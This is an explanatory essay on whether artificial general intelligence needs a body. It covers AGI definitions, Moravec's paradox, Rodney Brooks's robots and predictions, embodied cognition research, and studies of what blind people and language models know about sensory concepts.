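# Does general intelligence require a body? The case from robotics and embodied cognition, and its critics

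## Definitions of AGI and Moravec's paradox

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI with roughly the breadth of ability of a person. Researchers disagree about which abilities count, and the role of the body is one of their oldest disagreements. Many definitions are cognitive-only, covering what a person can do by thinking or at a computer but not physical tasks such as cooking or repairing a car. Some roboticists and cognitive scientists object that these definitions mislead because intelligence grows out of acting in the physical world. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has a related objection about training. He argues that a system that learns from language alone cannot understand the physical world.

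Whether AGI has arrived, and when, depends on how it is defined. A system that drafts contracts and writes software as well as a good professional but cannot crack an egg may qualify under a definition limited to cognitive tasks. If the definition also covers kitchen work, AGI will not arrive until robots can do that work too. Governments have started to use the term in official strategies, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell points out in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that differing definitions could change how such policies apply.

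### Two cognitive-only definitions

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to measure AGI by cognitive ability alone. It defines AGI as an AI that can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well ...". The paper scores AI systems on ten broad abilities, each worth 10%, using tests adapted from those that psychologists give to people. The abilities are derived from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed using factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which test results rise and fall together. A score of 100% means AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and its GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%.

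| Ability (10% each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

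In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models on their project page, so the 57% describes a system more than a year old. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) argued that the remaining progress would mostly take ordinary research and engineering. Adam Khoja, one of Hendrycks's co-authors, gave a 50% chance of a score of 95% or more by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030, and neither date depends on progress in robotics.

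Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left out motor skills and touch because they were interested in "the capabilities of the mind", which they treated as separate from the quality of its sensors and moving parts. Their closest test of movement measures how many circles the system can draw with a computer mouse in 20 seconds. They list bodily (kinesthetic) ability among the things their account of intelligence excludes, and they use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that make human labor obsolete, including physical labor.

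Their psychological theory, CHC, did not require them to leave out the body. It also lists smell, touch, kinesthetic and psychomotor abilities, as Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues note in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026). *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also uses CHC theory to grade AI, but keeps a separate sensory and motor score, citing the importance of the body in human cognition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a framework for judging claims that AGI has arrived, distinguishes the theory, which originated independently of AI, from the adaptation and weighting of the tests, which AI researchers chose later. The theory's independent origin makes it harder to pick the abilities at which a favored system happens to excel, but the omission of the body was one of the later choices.

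Google DeepMind researchers had already left physical tasks out of their definition of AGI two years earlier. In *Position: Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) grade systems by performance and generality, and describe general systems as covering a "wide range of non-physical tasks", including learning new skills. A "Competent AGI" must match at least the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023 they placed ChatGPT one level lower, at "Emerging AGI".

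In "Levels of AGI", Morris and colleagues observe that most existing definitions focus on cognitive tasks and that AI systems' physical abilities seem to lag behind their other abilities. They think physical skill makes a system more general but isn't required for AGI. They also concede that a system may need a body to acquire the world knowledge that some cognitive tasks demand. Their grounds for excluding physical skill are weaker than the one Hendrycks and colleagues give, because definitions and the state of robotics can both change. Hendrycks and colleagues treat hands and skin as peripherals of the mind, which is a position about what intelligence is.

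DeepMind's position has shifted a little. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose ten cognitive faculties. One of them, "generation", includes motor control of a body or robotic actuators, alongside writing, speech and computer use. The researchers don't detail touch, smell or the sense of temperature because the importance of these senses for intelligent behavior is unclear, though they grant that a system built for cooking or manufacturing could use them. They also leave open how to combine the tests within a faculty, so a system with no motor control might still do well at "generation", depending on the formula.

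### How the physical tasks dropped out

Early writers on human-level AI assumed that it would do physical work. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would read Shakespeare and grease a car. The physicist Mark Gubrud, who used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, meant systems that could be used in nearly any industrial or military operation that requires human intelligence.

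Mitchell writes in Scientific American that the term AGI caught on around 2000 among researchers who thought their field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess and wanted to return to broadly capable, humanlike machines. Once it became obvious that robots would go on struggling to handle objects, the common definitions stopped including physical tasks. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. If Mitchell is right, the physical requirement was dropped because it was hard to meet, without anyone having to show that it was irrelevant.

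The record partly supports Mitchell's summary, but the order of events is less tidy. Morris and colleagues do mention the lag in robotics when they explain their choice. But Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel, who popularized the term AGI from 2001, already described it as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do. People also kept proposing physical tests. The "coffee test", usually credited to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. In 2022 the psychologist Gary Marcus proposed five tests for AGI, one of which was to work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen. Three years later he co-authored the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which includes no such test. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". Read literally, that includes plumbing,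 but Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant to include physical work, since the company closed its robotics division in 2021.

### Four different claims

The claim that AGI needs a body can mean any of three things, and people often confuse these with a fourth, LeCun's claim about training.

- The definitional claim is that a definition of AGI must include physical tasks. Marcus's kitchen test is an example.
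- The developmental claim is that a system can become generally intelligent only by learning through a body. On this view a machine learns what "heavy" means by lifting things, and no quantity of text about weight will do instead.
- The constitutive claim is that bodily activity is part of what thinking is, so a mind without a body is not possible. A person who turns a jigsaw piece in the fingers to see where it fits is, on this view, already thinking with the hand.
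- The sensory-learning claim, LeCun's, is that human-level AI must learn from rich sensory data such as video, whether or not it has a body. A model that learns by predicting what happens next in a film clip would satisfy it.

None of these claims entails all the others. Suppose engineers train a system entirely on text and recorded video, install it in a robot, and the robot makes the coffee. The system has passed the test that the definitional claim demands, and if it is also generally intelligent in other ways, it is a counterexample to the developmental claim. Someone who accepts the developmental claim can still grade the finished machine on the ten abilities of Hendrycks and colleagues, since a body could be necessary for developing intelligence without being part of the test for it.

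The constitutive claim does not settle how a mind must learn, although it sounds like the strongest of the four. A complete adult mind copied into a newly built robot would think with a body it had never learned through. The constitutive claim also does not require a definition of AGI to include cooking. LeCun's sensory-learning claim involves no body at all, so it cannot establish any of the other three. The developmental claim comes closest to entailing another, because learning through a body normally supplies a great deal of the sensory data that LeCun's claim calls for.

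### Moravec's paradox

The difficulty with objects in Mitchell's history is known as Moravec's paradox. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that it is comparatively easy to give computers "adult level performance on intelligence tests or playing checkers", but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement.

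Moravec's paradox came out of laboratory work. One of the robots in Moravec's early research, the Stanford Cart, used a television camera to find its way around obstacles. *Robots That Rove* (Moravec, 1984) reports that it moved one meter at a time, computed for about 15 minutes before each move, and took about five hours to cross a large room. Reasoning programs performed much better. *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) mentions two desk-sized computers at Carnegie Mellon that played chess at grandmaster level if someone typed in the moves. At the time, roboticists could build only a complicated and unreliable machine to pick up the pieces.

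Moravec also tried to measure the gap, most fully in *The Senses Have no Future* (1997). The human retina resolves about a million regions and detects change about ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 computer operations to detect one edge or movement, so matching one retina would take about a billion operations a second. The brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times the volume, so Moravec multiplied by 10,000 as a compromise and estimated ten trillion operations a second for the whole brain. In 1991, when ordinary computers were far below that speed, he judged them to be a million times more powerful than people at arithmetic, about equal to them in narrow areas such as chess and theorem proving, and a million times less capable in perception and movement.

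Moravec explained the paradox by evolution. Animals have had to see and move to survive for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the brain have become very efficient at it. Because everyone has these skills, nobody notices how remarkable they are. Abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old, and people do it badly. Moravec argued that this is why it feels hard, even though it is only modestly difficult in itself. But in the same passage he called reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought" and said that it works only because much older sensorimotor knowledge supports it. These two claims are in tension, because if reasoning rests on that older knowledge, a machine that lacks it should have trouble reasoning about anything outside a closed game.

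Moravec's conclusion about bodies is more modest than his reputation suggests. He noticed that intelligence evolved in animals that move around. Octopuses and squid, for example, have large brains, while their mostly stationary shellfish relatives do not. From this he inferred in 1984 that mobile robots were "the most likely route" to common sense in machines. In *The Stanford Cart and the CMU Rover* (1990) he called work on the control and perception of a mobile machine "one of the best ways" to reach general AI. This is a weak form of the developmental claim, since it concerns which route is quickest. Even by this route, he expected robots to acquire their reasoning in the 2030s from programs that the conventional AI industry had developed separately. The roboticist Rodney Brooks took the same evolutionary argument much further.

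Moravec rejected the constitutive claim outright, at least for machines. In *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1992), he wrote that a human mind needs some sense of a body, since a person in a sensory deprivation tank begins to hallucinate after about twelve hours, but that a simulated body would be enough. He called a chess program, which uses a compact mathematical representation of positions and doesn't represent the wooden pieces, "a mind without a body". He also imagined bodiless programs at least as clever as people at physics, engineering and business.

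### Narayanan's criticism

In January 2026 the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan criticized the paradox in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published on AI as Normal Technology. His main complaint is that nobody has tested it. A test would require rating how hard each task in a sample is for people and for AI, and the result would depend heavily on how the sample was drawn.

Narayanan places tasks on a square, where difficulty for humans increases from left to right and difficulty for AI increases from bottom to top. The top left quarter holds tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines, such as playing soccer. The bottom right holds tasks that are hard for people and easy for machines, such as searching the web. AI researchers care about both kinds, because the first are good challenges and the second lead to useful products. The bottom left holds thousands of tasks that are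 easy for people and machines alike, such as judging how bright an image is or playing tic-tac-toe, and programmers solve them daily without attracting attention. The top right holds tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or reading undeciphered scripts, and serious researchers mostly avoid them. Anyone who looks only at the top left and bottom right will see a strong negative correlation between difficulty for humans and difficulty for AI, however tasks are distributed across the whole square.

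This is a good argument against the slogan that whatever is easy for people is hard for machines. It is weaker against what Moravec wrote in 1988, which compared two particular groups of tasks. The top right quarter also matters less for AGI than for Narayanan's purpose, because AGI would not have to forecast the stock market if the standard is what an ordinary adult can do.

Narayanan also disputes the evolutionary explanation. The reasoning programs that Moravec admired, such as the 1970s planner STRIPS, worked only in closed domains with fully specified rules and failed on real-world problems, which require common sense. Narayanan suggests that there may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning that a machine could learn without the evolutionarily older abilities beneath it. Moravec had recognized much of this in 1991, when he wrote that machines had succeeded only in "very narrow areas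 of rational thought" and complained that a medical program might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle.

People used to cite computer vision as a prime example of the paradox, but they stopped after 2012 or 2013, when deep learning sharply improved object recognition. Researchers had worked out most of the underlying ideas in the 1980s, before *Mind Children*, but had to wait for graphics processors fast enough to run them. Narayanan concludes that the paradox cannot predict which problems will stay hard, and that it gives false comfort to anyone who assumes robots will improve slowly. He is right about prediction, but the episode fits Moravec's own argument better than it fits the slogan. Moravec had said that machine perception was short of computing power by a factor of about a million and would improve as computers did. He was wrong about the method, because in 1991 he listed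 neural networks, the basis of deep learning, among the fads of the previous decade.

Narayanan wrote that AI reasoning good enough to replace human expertise in open-ended fields such as law or scientific research was "still very much unsolved". Later in 2026, AI systems proved long-open conjectures in mathematics, so his remark no longer holds for all of research. Mathematics may be a favorable case because a computer can check a proof, and Narayanan had suggested that the lack of such checks holds back machine reasoning in law.

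Moravec's paradox holds up only as an observation about the history of AI and a caution about tests. For decades machines did well on problems that people find intellectually demanding but failed at things small children do, and how hard a task is for a person turned out to be a poor guide to how much computation it requires. This means that even a score of 100% on written, visual and spoken tests is weak evidence that the same system could work in a kitchen. It does not show that robotics will always be harder than reasoning, or that a mind needs a body.

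## Rodney Brooks: physical grounding, robots and dated predictions

Moravec thought that mobile robots were the most likely route to machine intelligence. Rodney Brooks, who built robots at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and later co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, went further and argued that intelligence requires contact with the physical world. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) calls this the physical grounding hypothesis. It holds that an intelligent system must have "its representations grounded in the physical world". Such a system gets all its knowledge from physical sensors and expresses all its goals as physical action, not through typed input and output.

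Brooks argued against the idea behind most AI research at the time, that intelligence consists of manipulating symbols and that the reasoning part of a system need not know what the symbols stand for. In a classic exercise, a program planned how a monkey could reach some bananas, using symbols for boxes, bananas and one thing being above another. Those symbols are useless for deciding whether the bananas are rotten. Brooks thought that working out what to perceive for the task at hand was most of the problem, and that AI researchers had assumed it away.

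Brooks's main argument was based on how long evolution took. By his dates, single-celled life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, the first vertebrates 550 million years ago, and humans in roughly their present form only 2.5 million years ago. Agriculture, writing and expert knowledge are more recent still. Nearly all of that time therefore went into developing sensing and movement, which Brooks took to be the hard part of intelligence. He concluded that language and reason must be "all rather simple" once a creature can move around and react.

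Brooks considered another explanation for the same dates. Progress may have sped up because evolution had produced symbols, in which case AI researchers could skip the early stages and start with symbols. He rejected this because robots that planned with symbols performed worse than his own. That is weak evidence, since it compares a handful of machines from the first decades of robotics. The dates are also a poor measure of difficulty. Language may have arrived late because few animals had any use for it, rather than because it depends on everything that came before.

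### Allen and the subsumption architecture

Moravec's Stanford Cart was slow largely because it built a model of its surroundings before each move. Brooks built robots that kept no central model and continually checked their sensors. He argued that "the world is its own best model" because it is always up to date and contains every detail.

Brooks devised the subsumption architecture to control these robots. It divides the control program into layers. Each layer connects sensors to motors and produces a complete behavior without relying on the layers above. Engineers get the lowest layer working, leave it unchanged, and add the next one on top. The layers consist of finite state machines, simple units that change state when a message arrives or a timer runs out.

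Allen, the first of the robots, had sonar to measure distances and odometry to estimate how far it had traveled. It had three layers.

1. The avoid layer treated every sonar echo as a force pushing the robot away. The force fell with the square of the distance, so an object one meter away pushed four times as hard as one at two meters. The layer added up all the pushes and, if the total was large enough, moved the robot in the resulting direction. A separate reflex stopped the robot when something was directly in front of it.
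2. The wander layer picked a random direction about every 10 seconds and added it to the push from nearby obstacles.
3. The third layer used sonar to look for distant places and tried to head toward them.

With only the first layer running, Allen sat in the middle of a room until someone approached, then scurried away.

A higher layer takes control from a lower one by suppression. Its output wire joins a wire in the lower layer, and when it sends a message, that message briefly blocks the wire's original messages and continues in their place. In most of the later robots the block lasted less than a tenth of a second, so the lower layer took over again unless the higher layer kept sending messages.

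In Allen, the wander layer's combined direction suppressed the avoid layer's direction, and the third layer's heading suppressed the wander layer's random heading. The stopping reflex kept working. Obstacles could still divert the robot from its heading, so the third layer used odometry to measure where Allen had actually gone and sent corrections.

A more ambitious robot, Herbert, collected empty soda cans from people's desks. Its behaviors did not send each other internal signals. The one that found cans drove the robot up to a can, and the arm started to move when sensors on the wheels showed that the robot had stopped. The hand closed when anything broke a beam of infrared light between its fingers. A person could therefore hand Herbert a can, and it would carry on as though it had found the can itself. *Intelligence Without Reason* (Brooks, 1991) reports over 100 successful pickups,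 but only one run in which Herbert did the whole job from start to finish.

These robots showed that purposeful-looking behavior needs much less planning than most AI researchers had supposed. They are weaker evidence that intelligence must develop through a body, because Allen and Herbert did not learn their skills and engineers designed every layer.

### Kirsh's objection

In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, the cognitive scientist David Kirsh (1991) asked how far this approach could go. He granted that people do a great deal without reasoning. Someone doing a jigsaw puzzle, for example, can look for a distinctive corner or just try a piece, and need not plan ahead, because one correct placement never spoils another. But Kirsh took Brooks's position to be that 97% of human activity is like this, and he doubted it.

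The rest, he argued, requires concepts. To have the concept "red", a creature must be able to recognize what red things have in common and consider whether something else might be red too. Kirsh listed five kinds of activity for which the immediate surroundings do not supply enough guidance:

- dealing with other agents, whose behavior one has to predict
- preparing for events beyond the range of the senses
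- taking an objective view of a situation, as when following a new recipe or accepting advice
- solving problems, such as how much paper a parcel needs
- creative activity, including much of language

Making tea for guests mixes both sorts of activity. A robot like Herbert might pour and stir, but someone has to work out how many cups, saucers and biscuits the party needs, and arrange them on the tray so that nothing falls on the way to the parlor. Kirsh also saw a problem with how Brooks's robots recognized things. If a robot identifies a Coke can by a streak of red, its skill at grasping cans will not carry over to coffee cups.

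Kirsh explained the evolutionary dates differently. People with language can store what they learn and teach it to their children, so culture spreads information much faster than genes do. Human reasoning could therefore have developed quickly even if it isn't simple. This explanation is at least as good as Brooks's, and it removes most of the support the dates gave him.

In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks said he did not reject all internal representation. One of his group's robots, Toto, built a map of landmarks in an office and used it to find its way. But he refused the compromise of putting a conventional reasoning program on top of a reactive robot, and predicted that his approach could "cover the whole story" of human intelligence. Toto meets Kirsh's objection about remembering places out of sight, but not his objections about advice or recipes. Language models now handle those,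 and they did not develop from layered robots.

### Situated and embodied machines

In the same paper Brooks separated two properties that people tend to run together. A situated machine responds directly to the world as it is now, without working from an abstract description. An embodied machine has a body whose actions change the world and are felt back through its own senses. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, gives an example of each combination:

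| Machine | Situated | Embodied |
|---|---|---|
| A program that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers | No | No |
| A robot that someone throws into the air, and that moves its limbs to stop itself spinning | No | Yes |
| A robot face that converses with suitable words, tone and expressions | Yes | Not really |
| A warehouse robot that avoids people and moves easily when someone pushes it | Yes | Yes |

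The warehouse robot is a product of Brooks's own company, Robust.AI.

Brooks then argues, in what he calls the post's most important point, that current methods of training robots to walk and use their hands ignore the robots' forces and inertias or try to cancel them out. The result, he says, is a merely situated machine, "just apps with legs and arms". He makes an exception for suction grippers, whose soft cups adapt to an object's shape, so a robot may only need to see where to place them.

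The charge applies more to robots' hands than to their legs. In a discussion that AIhub (2026) published in November, the roboticist Joydeep Biswas said that most modern humanoid robots walk using controllers learned in simulation. Together with better hardware, this has produced robots that fall less often and no longer need people following them around. A simulator that models a robot's weight and momentum still captures part of embodiment. Such training is also consistent with Moravec's view that a simulated body might be enough.

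### Why video may not teach dexterity

Brooks set out his case about robot hands in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025). He begins with machine learning's successes in transcribing speech, labeling images and generating text. He argues that engineers carefully prepared the data in each case, whereas enthusiasts credit the successes to large amounts of data and very little human design. Speech systems, for example, divide sound into short frames and frequency bands, using techniques from telephone engineering. No comparable technology exists for recording touch, storing it and playing it back.

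This is why he thinks humanoid companies are collecting the wrong data. Figure and Tesla both said in 2025 that they would train robots on video of people doing manual tasks, but video does not record what the hands feel. A human hand has about 17,000 of one sensitive type of touch receptor, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. Brooks describes a demonstration from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anesthetized, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long.

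She still lit the match, using vision, the remaining feeling in her hand and a lifetime of practice. The demonstration shows that touch makes people much more dexterous, but not how much touch a useful robot would need. Also, not all companies rely on video alone. Four months earlier, in *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots*, Brooks had noted that some training data came from gloves that record finger motions and sometimes forces.

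Brooks also complains that robots are learning the wrong thing. They usually learn a policy, a rule that maps current sensor readings to the robot's next action. He thinks people often follow a plan and use touch to adjust it as they go. This brings him a little closer to Kirsh, although he suggests the plan might be a finite state machine, which he also used in Allen.

Brooks also concedes in the essay that language models became fluent without the grounding in real-world experience that everyone had expected them to need, and he writes that this set his own head spinning. In 1990 he had dismissed typed input and output and treated language as something that comes after sensing and moving, an order that language models reversed. A defender of his hypothesis could say that the models borrow their grounding from the people who wrote the text, but the hypothesis required the system itself to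 extract its knowledge from physical sensors, and language models did not do that.

Only Brooks's narrower claim about hands still holds. It matters for LeCun's claim about sensory learning because a film of someone cracking an egg does not record how hard they squeezed.

### The prediction scorecard

On January 1, 2018, Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050, just after his 95th birthday. Most have a "no earlier than" date, the earliest year he thinks the event could happen. Some also have a date by which it should happen.

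| Prediction about robots | No earlier than | Brooks's assessment in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dexterous hands generally available | 2030 (and by 2040) | Very slow progress on jointed hands; suction grippers much better |
| Finding its way around almost any US home | 2026 in a laboratory; 2030 as an expensive product; 2035 as an affordable one | No demonstration that copes with clutter and even a single step |
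| Physical help for elderly people with several tasks | 2028 | Scored as correct in July |
| Carrying a package from a vehicle to inside the front door | 2025 in a laboratory; 2028 in use | No plausible demonstration; the 2028 date scored as correct in July |
| Seeming as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | 2048 | Still open |

Brooks gave the July scores in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, which settled the elder care and delivery predictions 18 months early because he saw no chance of either robot being in use by 2028. He also said his dates for home robots on sale were "in real danger" because nobody had demonstrated one. This is backward by his own rules, since a "no earlier than" date is wrong only if the robot arrives before it, and a long delay makes that less likely.

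Brooks admits several misses. He predicted that the next big thing in AI would emerge between 2023 and 2027 from work already published, but had no idea it would be language models. He expected a conversational agent with long-term context to be in use by 2025 and now calls that too optimistic. He also did not foresee how often SpaceX would launch its Falcon 9 rocket, which went from 46 launches to 582 in eight years.

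Brooks's scorecard makes him more accountable than most technology forecasters, but he grades himself, sometimes generously. For example, he predicted a next big thing "beyond deep learning" and counted language models as a success, although he explains in the same post that they are built on deep learning networks. "No earlier than" dates also favor cautious forecasters, because someone who set every date at 2100 would score perfectly for decades. Brooks's dates were more informative in 2018, when many people expected these machines sooner.

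In 2025 Brooks added new predictions in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*. He predicts that usable robot dexterity will "remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036", and that walking humanoids will stay unsafe near people without new kinds of mechanical system. He has since said that dexterity could improve markedly and still be pathetic, so it is hard to say what would prove that dexterity prediction wrong.

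Brooks expects delay partly for historical reasons. *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* estimates that a new research idea takes 10 to 20 years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and that even software typically needs 20 years or more to spread widely. When a reader suggested that AI might be shortening these cycles, Brooks called this the mistake of thinking that this time is different. His examples cannot show whether the reader was right, because they come from periods when AI did little of the research.

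Brooks also has a commercial interest in doubting humanoids. His company, Robust.AI, sells wheeled robots, and he says that investors have asked him why he bothers when humanoids will soon take over. His temperament also inclines him to doubt them. In *He's the Godfather of Modern Robotics*, Fernholz quotes him as liking to find an assumption that everyone shares "and negate that thing". But he has sold robots that work in factories and homes, which gives him good reason to distrust a polished video.

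More fundamentally, few of the entries bear on whether intelligence needs a body. A robot may fail to lift someone out of bed, for example, because its motors are weak or its skin cannot feel. The entry on the dog comes closer, as does the one predicting an AI with the continuous existence of a mouse no earlier than 2030, but Brooks has not defined a test for either.

### What robots can do in late 2026

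Other roboticists largely support Brooks on the practical question. Biswas told AIhub that functioning humanoids able to replace people in everyday settings do not exist, and that a wheeled robot is usually better for simple jobs such as moving a block. Biswas also said that robots had improved sharply over the past couple of years. The 2026 RoboCup, an international robot soccer competition, drew 55 humanoid teams and included a demonstration match with 11 robots on each side. Its trustees, who play against the robots every year, now find it less easy.

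Unlike a stranger's house, a soccer field is flat and familiar. In July Brooks complained that the homes in videos of humanoid robots are film sets with wide, clear walkways and nobody else around. But his scorecard does not record success rates, and he decides which demonstrations count. For instance, he excludes small four-legged robots because they are unsafe around children and cannot do household work.

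Robots learn to handle objects best in tasks that depend little on touch. Benjie Holson, a colleague whom Brooks quotes, described robots that learn to fold towels and T-shirts after people guide them hundreds of times through a task lasting 10 to 30 seconds. Folding cloth is relatively easy because the robot can see whether it has a grip, only needs to open and close its hand, and can be off by one to three centimeters. Holson's proposed tests include hanging up a dress shirt that has one sleeve inside out and cleaning peanut butter off the robot's own hand.

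Many developers now start from vision-language-action models, which are trained first on text and images and then on examples of robot movement. Brooks counts them among the fashionable technologies he expects to disappoint. They are the most direct test of his 1990 hypothesis, because much of their information about kitchens comes from descriptions and pictures. If a robot using one of these models could cook reliably in many unfamiliar homes, the hypothesis would be false, even if the robot also needed sensitive fingertips to hold eggs. If it kept dropping the eggs, that would support Brooks's argument about touch but would not show that the model could not think.

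## Embodied cognition and Yann LeCun on what language leaves out

Brooks distrusted typed input because he thought symbols mean nothing to a machine that has no contact with the things they stand for. In 1990, the year Brooks published *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named this difficulty the symbol grounding problem. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) describes it as the question of how the symbols in an AI system can have meanings of their own, independent of the people who interpret them. In Harnad's example, someone who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary can look up a word, then the words in its definition, and continue forever without learning what any of them refers to.

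*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) describes Harnad's proposed solution to the problem. A system first learns to tell sensory inputs apart and sort them into categories. The names of these categories become a basic set of grounded symbols, from which the system can build all its other symbols. For example, someone who can recognize horses and stripes, and is told that a zebra is a striped horse, will recognize a zebra on first seeing one. This supports a view close to LeCun's sensory-learning claim. Harnad wanted movement as well as perception, but a camera could provide the visual input needed to learn to recognize horses and stripes.

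Harnad aimed the problem at programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, not at neural networks. In *Language writ large* (2025), he holds that language models have no sensorimotor grounding, and suggests that they do so well because of constraints inherent in human language at a large scale. This is a considerable concession, because he had argued that the person with the dictionary would get nowhere.

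The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson applied a similar idea to abstract thought. In *Metaphors We Live By* (1980), they pointed out that people habitually describe abstract things in bodily terms, saying that prices rise, a friend is warm, or a debater attacks a weak point. *Philosophy in the Flesh* (1999) traces many such metaphors to childhood. A child sees the level go up whenever someone pours more water into a glass, and comes to think of "more" as "up". If Lakoff and Johnson are right, the developmental claim is at least partly true of people. The argument is weaker for machines, because these metaphors are also patterns in language, and a model can learn from text that prices rise and fall.

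Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch went further in *The Embodied Mind* (1991) with a version of the constitutive claim. They argued that cognition is a kind of action, in which a creature's perception and movement depend on each other. They denied that a mind works by building an internal picture of a world that is already there.

One experiment they cite is better evidence for the developmental claim. In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in the dark, except during sessions in a carousel where one kitten walked and pulled another in a basket. Both saw much the same things. The walking kittens learned to guide their movements by sight. The passengers did not, and they failed to avoid an apparent drop, but they recovered within days once they could move freely in the light.

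### A failed replication

If people understand a sentence about an action partly by simulating it, the sentence should affect movements they make at the same time. In 2002 Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak asked people whether sentences such as "Art handed you the pen" made sense. People answered by moving a hand toward or away from their bodies, and they responded faster when they moved in the direction the sentence described. In the first experiment, with 35 people, this action-sentence compatibility effect was 155 milliseconds, and the average response time was 1,766 milliseconds.

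Morey, Kaschak and colleagues (2021), in *A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)*, repeated a later version of the experiment in 18 laboratories, with Glenberg taking part. They published their methods in advance and committed to treating any effect below 50 milliseconds as negligible. Across 1,278 people, the average effect was essentially zero, and no laboratory found a reliable effect.

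Some embodiment researchers dispute what this means. *Embodied Processing at Six Linguistic Granularity Levels*, a consensus paper, notes that the results from almost every laboratory had two peaks, as if some people showed the effect and others showed its opposite. It also calls the procedure complex, because people had to decide on each trial whether to respond and in which direction. The two peaks are worth testing in another experiment, but the original theory predicted that matching movements would be faster, not that they would help some people and hinder others.

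Morey and colleagues caution that other evidence remains, including brain scans that show motor activity while people process language. But that activity could be a by-product of understanding. To support the constitutive claim, researchers would have to show that people understand less when the motor activity is missing.

### What people blind from birth know about color

Color is a good test of what language can teach, because it cannot be heard or touched. *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) describes a study in which Judy Kim and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University compared 20 people blind from birth with 19 sighted people. According to the National Eye Institute's *Blind People Can't See Color but Understand It the Same Way* (2021), the blind participants understood both that two bananas are likely to be the same color and why.

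In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025) studied how blind people work out what objects look like. They asked 19 people blind from birth and 59 sighted people how many colors 60 manufactured objects were likely to have. Half the objects had a purpose that calls for many colors, such as a fairy tale book, and half did not, such as an instruction manual. The blind participants' answers had an average correlation of 0.59 with those of a sighted reference group, compared with 0.72 for other sighted people. Blind participants often reasoned from the maker's purpose, for instance that bright colors hold a child's attention. The researchers also asked GPT-4 the same questions, and its answers had a correlation of 0.5 with each group's.

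Blind people's knowledge of appearance has gaps. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an earlier study in which blind and sighted people agreed that elephants are larger than cows, but only sighted people judged bears larger than cows. So people can learn a great deal, but not everything, about a sense they lack. These studies do not refute the developmental claim, because blind people still learn through their bodies.

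### How language models rate words

Language models have no senses. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared word ratings from four models with those from people, using about 4,442 words. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini rated each word on 18 scales, following instructions that people had been given in earlier surveys. Some scales measured emotion or how easy something is to imagine. Others measured how much one experiences something, such as a flower, by smelling it or by moving one's torso.

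The researchers then checked whether each model agreed with individual people at least as well as people agreed with one another. They tested four models on seven general scales (28 comparisons), six sensory scales (24), and five scales for parts of the body (20).

| Type of scale | Comparisons in which the model did no worse than a person |
|---|---|
| General, such as emotion and size | 16 of 28 |
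| Sensory | 4 of 24 |
| Movement | 2 of 20 |

GPT-4's results weaken this evidence that text leaves out the body, because it achieved all six of the sensory and movement successes. On the scales for touch and for the hand and arm, it agreed with individual people slightly better than they agreed with each other, although it has never touched anything. Xu and colleagues attribute much of its advantage over GPT-3.5 to training on images, since it improved most on vision-related scales. But the two models also differ in other ways, and Hauptman and colleagues describe the GPT-4 they tested as trained only on text. These accounts conflict, so neither study cleanly separates what GPT-4 learned from text and what it learned from images.

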